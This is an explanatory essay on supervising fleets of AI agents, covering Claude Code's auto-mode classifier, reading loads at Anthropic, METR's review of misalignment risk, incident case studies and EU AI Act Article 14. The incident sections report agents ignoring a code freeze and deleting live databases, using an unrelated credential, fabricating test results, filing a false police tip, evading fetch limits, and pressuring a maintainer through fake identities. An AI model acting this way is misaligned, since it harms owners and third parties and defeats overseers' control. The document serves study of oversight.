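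The return to manual approval is a form of escalation. A person who sees a prompt after three blocks has a reason to read it carefully, unlike someone seeing their hundredth routine prompt. This may help, although Anthropic hasn't reported how well people judge these prompts. Escalation happens only when an agent keeps trying things the classifier recognises as dangerous. If the classifier mislabels a dangerous action as safe, the action goes ahead without a prompt.

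Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day that need review, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes five dangerous actions a day. If people reviewed every action and caught the dangerous ones at the testers' rate, about four a day would get through. At the classifier's rate from the same study, about one would get through every two days. If the classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the agents would have to find another way about 200 times a day, or four times each. The company would be much safer with the classifier, but some dangerous actions would still get through, and doubling the number of agents would double that number.

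Anthropic recommends that people using auto mode still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. It also concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

### Who holds authority in auto mode

Under the original design, the programmer decided whether to allow each command. In auto mode, Anthropic supplies the classifier and its default rules, but companies and users can change much of what it enforces.

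According to Anthropic's documentation, a company's administrators can prohibit an action outright. The prohibition applies before the action reaches the classifier, and neither the programmer nor the classifier can override it. Administrators and programmers can also require a human decision for particular commands, such as those that publish code, which keeps management by consent for those commands and leaves the rest to the classifier.

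Other rules block destructive actions unless the user has clearly asked for them. Telling the agent to "force-push this branch", which can overwrite other people's work, counts as permission, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. Programmers can add exceptions that override some of the company's rules of this kind, so administrators who want a limit that programmers can't override need an outright prohibition.

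The programmer's authority therefore lies mostly in what they write before the agent acts, which is difficult for the classifier to interpret. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The refund shop's payment system can't make this mistake, because it only compares a sum with 100 euros. Auto mode has some limits as firm as that, but many of its rules are sentences that a model has to apply to a new situation.

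If the programmer does nothing, only the actions the classifier approves go ahead. The programmer is on the loop for most of the session, while the people who wrote the prohibitions are in command of the actions they prohibit. Until Anthropic changed the default in August, users who had never chosen a mode refused the next command by doing nothing. After the change, doing nothing left the decision to a model.

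Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification, which removes some of the points at which a person used to make a decision. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and described these stops as an important kind of oversight. The agent may still ask if the user's request depends on it, but users who want to be consulted now have more reason to say so.

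### Are approvals still worth having?

One reason to approve actions is to learn what the agent does. A newcomer who reads its commands for a week learns which ones are routine and where it tends to go wrong. Participants in the first browser study also expected that more experience would teach them where to concentrate their checks. Such learning might explain why experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often.

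If so, the new default has a hidden drawback. The experienced users in the February study had started with a product that asked them to approve each action. People who join now start in auto mode and may never see those requests, so they might not develop the same sense of when to step in. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the second generation of plant operators, who never ran the process by hand. There is no evidence yet on whether this happens with Claude Code, and programmers can also learn by reading the finished code. A company could have new staff use manual approval for their first few weeks. The testers' results suggest this would catch few dangerous commands, but it might still teach the staff something.

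Approvals also make it clear who is responsible, because if a command erases a database, there is a record of who approved it. But that person may have decided less than the record suggests. Someone who approved the command as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon consented only formally, and the company can then blame them for a failure that its own procedure made likely.

In a June 2026 interview with The Register, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on approvals. According to The Next Web, he compared reviewers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, respond less reliably and eventually miss a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to decline in the same way, from doing a good job to an okay one and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

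He calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. The tester study couldn't measure habits that form over weeks, because each session was too short. Normalisation of deviance would also predict the growing number of standing rules in Claude Code. A programmer who has approved a thousand harmless Python commands has learned that a rule allowing all Python commands saves time and appears to do no harm.

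Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs distinguish what an agent did on someone's behalf from what that person did themselves. This is more honest than having people approve requests without reading them. It also gives people a reason to think about an agent's permissions before they start it, when the permissions are still easy to change.

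But responsibility doesn't by itself prevent damage, and a person who deploys fifty agents can't follow all their work. Amazon therefore also prohibits destructive actions and limits each agent's access. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after a series of incidents, Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI. The company said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

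The two positions are compatible if the senior engineers review finished changes instead of approving every command. They then make fewer decisions, each about work they have the expertise to judge. The reviews could still get worse if the number of changes grows faster than the number of senior engineers.

In February, Anthropic argued that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its later data support this for routine commands, although the company would also benefit commercially if lawmakers agreed. The data don't support removing people from the few decisions that could do serious harm, and Anthropic still recommends human review for those. A law could require approval for those actions alone, but someone would have to list them in advance, and a command that looks harmless can be dangerous if run in the wrong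 folder.

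## A company with more agent hours than human hours: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's staff use the company's own agents for much of their work. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code and that human code review had become the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study the company published in October, found that by August the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The study drew on employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and 17 long interviews.

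For someone with a 40-hour week, that is 240 agent hours. If the agents run only while their user is at work, an average of six run at once, about as many as operators could manage in the drone simulators. If they also run at night and at weekends, the average is between one and two. The ratio was higher in the research organisation, at 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

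The August ratio of six to one leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of the study, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the combined hours of both kinds of agent had already passed human hours in March. An agent that takes instructions from an employee eventually finishes or gets stuck, and then waits, but one that runs by itself may carry on whether or not anybody looks at it. The omitted agents are therefore the ones that most need some other form of control.

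### What the waiting time measures

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. The headline, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, comes from an employee's description of the job.

Elapsed time includes hours when staff were away, so the figure does not prove that they are overwhelmed. Suppose an agent works for three hours and 45 minutes and finishes at six in the evening, and its user gives it the next task at nine the following morning. The agent has waited 80% of the time, although the user was never slow to answer. A 40-hour working week is 24% of the hours in a week, so an agent that works throughout its user's working hours and at no other time is idle for 76% of the week.

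Meetings add to the waiting. An agent that finishes during an hour-long meeting may wait for most of that hour. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase came from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little and does no damage. The danger is that people will treat the waiting as waste and answer faster to reduce it, like the refund employee whose queue of approvals keeps growing. One Anthropic employee told the researchers about an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. That pressure doesn't encourage people to leave an agent waiting while they read its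 work properly.

### How long it would take to read everything

The study's estimate of reading time is better evidence that the fleet has grown too large for its supervisors to oversee. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers assumed that a token is 0.75 of a word and that a person reads 250 words a minute, or 15,000 words (20,000 tokens) an hour.

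They then calculated how long an employee would need to read what their agents produce in a week. The hours below are the ones Hochstein reports, and the other columns follow from them:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Words | Full-time readers needed per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 0.3 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 0.65 |
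| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 1.1 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 10.6 |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who never slept could read about 40% of the output. A team of 100 engineers would need 1,060 people to read for them.

These numbers are rough. A speed of 250 words a minute suits ordinary prose, and people read unfamiliar code much more slowly. Finding a mistake also takes longer than reading, because the reader has to compare the text with something else. But agents produce a lot that nobody needs to see, such as abandoned attempts and lists of files. Even if only a tenth of the output mattered, an engineer would need 42 hours a week to read that tenth, more than the whole working week.

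This rules out complete human review in engineering and research. If people had to read everything before an agent acted, the agents would wait in a queue that never cleared. Letting the agents act first would end the wait, but unread records would still pile up. Finance staff could review everything only by neglecting all their other work. Marketing staff could do it if they were willing to spend 12 hours a week on it, though few seem likely to.

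An engineer who spent one full day a week reading would get through about 2% of the output. Like the refund employee's daily sample, a random 2% would be much more likely to reveal a recurring fault than a single dangerous action. A fault that occurs in 100 separate places has an 87% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. If the output doubles and the reading time stays the same, the sample shrinks to 1%.

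An engineer can still approve a one-page plan, have the system run tests on the result, and forbid the agent to touch the live database without reading most of the 6.4 million words. The reading estimate is a reason to put human decisions where there is less to read. It also means that people will probably miss anything the plan, tests and prohibitions don't cover.

### Fivefold output and the revert rate

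Engineers at Anthropic committed code (added finished changes to the shared program) about five times as often in 2026 as in December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters' output of code rose considerably. According to the Korean summary, colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code people had written, though one would expect more mistakes to get through if people read a shrinking share of the work.

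This is encouraging, but reverts count only the problems that somebody noticed. If reviewers miss more mistakes because they have five times as much to review, the revert rate can stay level while quality falls. The same rate also means more faults in total when engineers make more changes. If 2% of changes are reverted, an engineer who makes 500 changes instead of 100 causes ten reverts instead of two. The researchers also warn that engineers did not adopt agents at random, so the adopters may already have been better or more productive.

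Review by colleagues also has to keep up with the number of changes. If an engineer used to submit ten changes a week and each took a colleague ten minutes to review, the reviews took an hour and 40 minutes. At that rate, fifty changes would take more than eight hours. To spend no more time than before, the colleague can give each change two minutes or let software do some of the reviewing.

### Agents that manage other agents

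Anthropic's staff have responded by spending more of their effort managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes monitoring chains of agents that pass work to one another and building tools that show what agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

This is a share of sessions, although some coverage reported it as a share of working time. An employee who supervises an agent by reading its report for an hour, without typing anything, may add nothing to the figure. A request for Claude to build a dashboard counts even if nobody looks at the dashboard. The rise shows that staff are asking for more help with managing agents, but it is weak evidence of how closely they watch those agents.

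Agents don't distinguish well between their urgent and trivial requests. An engineer compared them to someone who makes opening a juice box sound as serious as a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an older list of requirements for automation that works alongside people, by Gary Klein, David Woods and others. One requirement is that the machine should be able to work out what the people around it are doing and intending, which an agent needs in order to judge when to interrupt them.

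Some staff have therefore set up an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. Suppose an engineer's agents make 200 requests a day, two of them urgent, and each takes a minute to read. Reading them all would take more than three hours. A sorting agent that passes on only 20 would cut this to 20 minutes. But if it misclassifies one urgent request in ten, the engineer will miss one every five days on average, without knowing when. People are also less likely to check the sorting agent than any other agent, because they use it to reduce the amount they have to check.

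Others have one agent review another's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each misses 10% of faults independently, 1% get past both. If the second misses half of the faults the first missed, perhaps because both run on the same model, 5% get past both. Anthropic's engineers have also given agents performance reviews, which could expose an agent that regularly does poor work if the review draws on more than the agent's own summaries.

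Staff also write specifications for runs that involve several agents. This is command in advance, like the drone commander's plan, and it lets people focus on a document short enough to read. But like a refund ceiling written into the agents' instructions, a specification works only if the agents follow it.

### Checking actions with software

When people can't read the output, software does most of the checking. In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI developers to coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic proposed three measures that would help the public follow what happens inside those companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how computing power is divided, and how well people can oversee agents and intervene in what they do. Wheatley (2026) explains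 in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one reason for measuring oversight is that agents now hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents. An employee who chose the first agent may never learn that the others exist.

The oversight measure covers only what Anthropic's internal agents do on the company's own systems, so a good score would not mean that customers supervise their agents well.

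In any such figure, "checked" can mean several things. A check before an action can prevent it, while a check an hour later can only limit the damage. A program may have done the checking, with a person seeing only what it flagged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after the fact, from blocking interventions, which can stop something from happening. The blocking interventions include restricted environments for agents, classifiers that refuse actions, and reviews of code changes.

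People also have to review the actions that monitoring software flags. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once and each takes 30 actions an hour, for a total of 900,000. If the software flags one action in 1,000, that is 900 flags an hour. At two minutes per flag, 30 people would have to review flags continuously, and covering every hour of the week would take 126 full-time staff. If the software flagged one action in 10,000, about 13 full-time staff would be enough.

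Most of those flags would be false alarms. If one action in a million is dangerous, there is roughly one dangerous action an hour. Even if the software catches them all, a reader would see about one real danger in every 1,000 flags. Few people would stay alert under those conditions. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code had far fewer prompts to read. The company could add a second program to reduce the number of flags, but each program would also discard some of the real dangers. If each kept 90% of the real dangers it checked, 81% would remain after both.

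Somebody also has to notice when the monitoring stops working, as Bainbridge warned about alarms in the 1980s. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. The gap concerned a different danger from badly behaved internal agents, but it shows how long a monitoring failure can go unnoticed, because a classifier that isn't running produces the same empty list as one that finds nothing wrong.

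### An outside review of the monitoring

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It considers its models unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that shows up in every situation. The company thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations, but it calls prevention only "somewhat likely" if a model had hidden aims in every situation.

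METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

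They judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. An agent that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe even under poor supervision. Limited ability thus restricts agents as a limit set in advance would, except that nobody set it and the next model may remove it. As models improve, the case for low risk will have to depend more on monitoring, while the number of actions to monitor grows.

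METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on a company's permission and documents is in a weak position to find what the company has missed.

An earlier review, published by METR (2026) in May, was similarly divided. It agreed with Anthropic's claim that one of its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because later evidence showed that the model couldn't do the research, so in both reviews the reassurance came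 from what the models could not yet do.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could then check what happened to each flag in a sample, which no outsider can do from a report. The terms of their access would determine whether they could publish unwelcome findings, and METR expects different terms for its own future work.

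### How typical is Anthropic?

Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the agents, its staff know their weaknesses better than most users do, and much of its work is software, which a computer can partly test. Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing because the company was preparing to sell shares when it appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. A finding that agents work too fast for people to keep up is good advertising for the agents. The unflattering details, such as the sorting agents and the 424 hours, are more believable because they also describe a problem the company hasn't solved.

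Companies that use agents far less than Anthropic's engineers do would still have the reading problem. The engineers have 35 times as much agent output to read as the marketing staff, so a company whose employees use agents one thirty-fifth as heavily as the engineers would still have 12 hours of reading per person each week. Complete review probably becomes unrealistic in an ordinary office long before agents outnumber people.

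The ratio of machines to people is a poor way to compare how hard oversight is at different companies. Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote assistant, and Anthropic has about six agent hours for each human hour. Waymo's assistants still have the more manageable job, because they only answer short questions, while Anthropic's engineers have to judge work that can run to thousands of pages.

In November Anthropic published *Working with AI* (2026), a broader study based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. It distinguishes automation that managers impose, experiments that employees start, and the reorganisation of whole workplaces around AI. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising. The study can't show whether other firms have the same trouble with attention, because all the companies were Anthropic's customers and the interviews concerned jobs and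 work more than the control of agents.

The first two patterns suggest different weaknesses in oversight. When managers choose what to automate, they can set one budget and one list of forbidden actions for all agents, but they may not know the work well enough to set them sensibly. When employees set up their own agents, each employee knows the task, but there may be nobody who knows how many agents the company has or what they can all access. Amazon's approach fits the second pattern, since it holds the person who deploys an agent responsible and restricts what any agent can do.

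Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reported from the same interviews that leaders who push AI can also make workers feel watched. At Anthropic, work done in private messages and unrecorded meetings has become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Records help agents do their jobs and help people check the agents, but they also expose the staff. Mitchell and her colleagues had the same worry about monitoring reviewers.

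Anthropic most resembles the other companies in its hiring. The 58 firms reported few layoffs but less hiring. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. Managers now look for judgement and the ability to work independently more than technical expertise. The company roughly tripled in size over the past year, so if its technical staff grew at the same rate, it now has about twice as many juniors as before.

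Engineers used to learn what a bad change looks like by doing the routine coding that agents have taken over. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. New engineers might instead learn judgement by supervising agents from their first day. A company could test this by giving juniors and experienced staff the same agent-written changes, with known faults inserted, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

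## Agents that crossed their limits: deleted databases and actions noticed late

An engineer who can read only a small part of what an agent writes has to rely on the limits set for the agent. In two widely reported cases, an agent deleted a company's live database even though the owner thought the agent's instructions ruled that out.

### SaaStr and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the platform Replit that writes programs from users' descriptions. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on a web app for a database of business contacts. Both the app and the database were inside Replit.

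Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to his screenshots, quoted by SFist (2025).

Lemkin was therefore supposed to approve every change, but nothing in Replit made the agent wait for him, so it could go ahead without his answer. He had some warning of this. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post in which he complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes" but also described how excited he had been to get back to it. The earlier breaches had presumably done him little harm.

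The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes, and Replit recovered the data. The agent had also produced fake data and false test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. Lemkin was relying on an unreliable source to tell him what had gone wrong and whether he could still fix it.

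Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders". Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company's fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer. These fixes don't depend on the agent following orders. An agent that can reach only a test copy of the database can't destroy anything customers use, even if it ignores a freeze.

### PocketOS and the forgotten credential

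PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described what followed in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway's tokens gave full rights over everything in the account. The agent sent one command, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the live database was gone nine seconds later. Railway kept the volume's backups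 on the same volume, so the command deleted them too.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

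When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text, and it may not identify the cause.

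Read literally, the rule didn't cover the deletion, because deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a command in git, a program that keeps track of versions of code. Crane and the agent, in its reply, both treat the deletion as a breach anyway, and any sensible employee would have understood the rule to forbid it.

Crane blamed Cursor, which advertises guardrails against destroying live systems, and Railway, whose failings he thought were arguably worse. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed PocketOS for giving an agent access to its production environment. In Crane's account, the company did so unknowingly because it thought the token could only manage web addresses, but the token had no such limit. Railway's chief executive was apparently surprised too, replying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

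### Stated limits and enforced limits

Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives, are "advisory, not enforcing". The same is true of Lemkin's freeze. An agent can ignore an instruction not to delete anything, but the deletion will fail if its credentials don't allow it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was also only a stated limit, because it relied on staff remembering it.

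The difference between giving agents a rule and blocking the action with a permission matters more as a fleet grows, because the permission works as well for 200 agents as for one, while violations of the rule add up. Suppose each agent follows a rule 99.9% of the time and meets ten situations a day in which the rule applies. One agent would break it about once in 100 days, 50 agents about every other day, and 200 agents about twice a day.

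But an enforced limit only blocks the routes it covers. Even if the refund shop's payment system rejects every payment above 100 euros, an agent that finds the accountant's bank login in a shared folder could still make a larger one. Agents do look for ways around limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages, and getting past restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.

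Instructions remain useful because permissions can't easily account for context. A company can block an agent from deleting a volume, but it can't easily set a permission that allows deletion only if nobody needs the volume. Removing every dangerous permission may also leave agents unable to do their job. It is sensible to rely on instructions for ordinary judgement and use permissions to block the few actions the company couldn't recover from.

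Crane wanted services to make users confirm destructive actions through a step that an agent can't complete itself, such as replying to a text message. That would bring back management by consent for rare, serious actions. Claude Code's users approve nearly every routine prompt, but a message about erasing the live database would at least be unusual enough to attract attention.

Railway also applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. This is management by exception with much more time for a person to intervene. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS agent in nine seconds, but by Saturday morning everyone involved knew the data was missing. With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion.

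### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

The two founders quickly learned that their databases had been deleted because their products stopped working. Many mistakes cause no disruption that the person in charge would notice. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

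Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. So the model didn't clearly break a stated limit. Whoever wrote the list hadn't thought of this case, which is a common problem with lists of prohibited actions. Blocking the agent from sending any data to a website would have prevented the tip, but also many of the harmless tasks.

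Claude submitted the false tip late on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they had not known about the tip until then, and that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. It was lucky that the tip was marked as spam, because nobody at Anthropic was in a position to stop it.

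The false tip was complete as soon as the model submitted it, so even an alert employee could have stopped it only by reading the text while the model was still filling in the form. Late detection also allows a fault to repeat. If a fleet of 50 agents takes a total of five dangerous actions a day, it will have taken 360 by the time somebody notices on the 72nd day.

Another incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers believed, and had told the models, that the tests ran in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. The limit had again been stated but not enforced.

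Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was found only in August, when the company was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 70 working years. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious.

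In response to the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It stopped relying on people and monitors to catch bad actions in these tests and withdrew the permission that made the actions possible, so the limit applied whether or not anyone was watching. The company also began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

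Anthropic says it has built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases it described. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. The tip arose from an action that nobody had thought to prohibit. Anthropic considers the October cases to have had minimal real-world impact. Apart from the tip, it attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. If that is right, Claude may respond to a new restriction that blocks one route by looking for another.

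### A reviewer who refused

In the same month as the false tip, a person did stop an agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could solve a security challenge. As usual in such tests, it had left internet access open and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

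In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer about the change, and the agent tried to discredit him from another account, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

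This was enforced management by consent. The agent could propose any change, but the code would not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it. Lemkin had asked for the same arrangement, but no system enforced it.

The maintainer was also better placed to decide carefully than someone who approves an agent's commands all day. The proposal came from a stranger, it stayed on the page for as long as anyone wanted to study it, and the maintainer lost nothing by refusing it. An outsider also read it. A company could copy some of this by letting a second person see what an agent proposes, although Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone. Unlike those students, Demir formed a suspicion independently and voiced it.

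AISI didn't treat the refusal as proof that human review is enough. It said the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance where a technical barrier would have been more reliable. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. It is now adding such monitoring and tightening network controls. Open internet access is no longer standard in its security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

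### What incident reports leave out

Crane lists several other occasions on which Cursor's agent ignored instructions, and calls them a track record. They show that the failure has happened more than once, but not how often it happens, because people rarely post about an agent that obeyed a freeze. Enforced limits are even less visible when they work. If PocketOS's token had covered only web addresses, the agent would have received an error message and Crane would have had no incident to report.

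Counting incidents can make the better design look worse. Suppose people run 10 million sessions with only written instructions, and one in 100,000 ends in serious damage, for a total of 100 incidents. Another design fails in one session out of 10,000, but people use it for only 100,000 sessions, so it produces ten incidents. The second design looks much safer in the news even though it fails ten times as often.

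The few reports that give totals show very different rates. In the British test, one model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's scan found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts. The British runs combined a hard task with open internet access and missing safeguards, while most of Anthropic's transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so neither figure is a sensible estimate for fifty refund agents.

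A company can collect some of the missing evidence by recording every action its permissions block. Suppose the refund agents are told to ask before paying more than 100 euros, and the payment system enforces the same rule. About 5,000 of the 100,000 refunds in a month exceed that limit. If the system blocks three attempts to pay without asking, the instruction alone would have failed in about one of every 1,700 cases. The log would still miss any payment an agent made by a route the system doesn't check.

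## What the law asks of the human overseer: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The companies in the previous cases largely chose how to supervise their agents. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will restrict that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A shop's refund agents would probably not count as high-risk.

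Article 14 contains the main requirements for human oversight. It covers how the provider (the company that develops the system) designs it. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Neither article places a duty on the individual employee who oversees the system.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The first paragraph requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't justify selling an inaccurate system by promising human oversight.

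The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
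- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, the tendency known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, and people can know about the bias and still show it. Students in Skitka's study still followed bad automated instructions after training on this kind of error.

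A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check may add less than it seems to, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake. Where EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, even though a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest when these authorities use the system.

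The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Otherwise it can organise its staff as it likes.

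### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The legislators' reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

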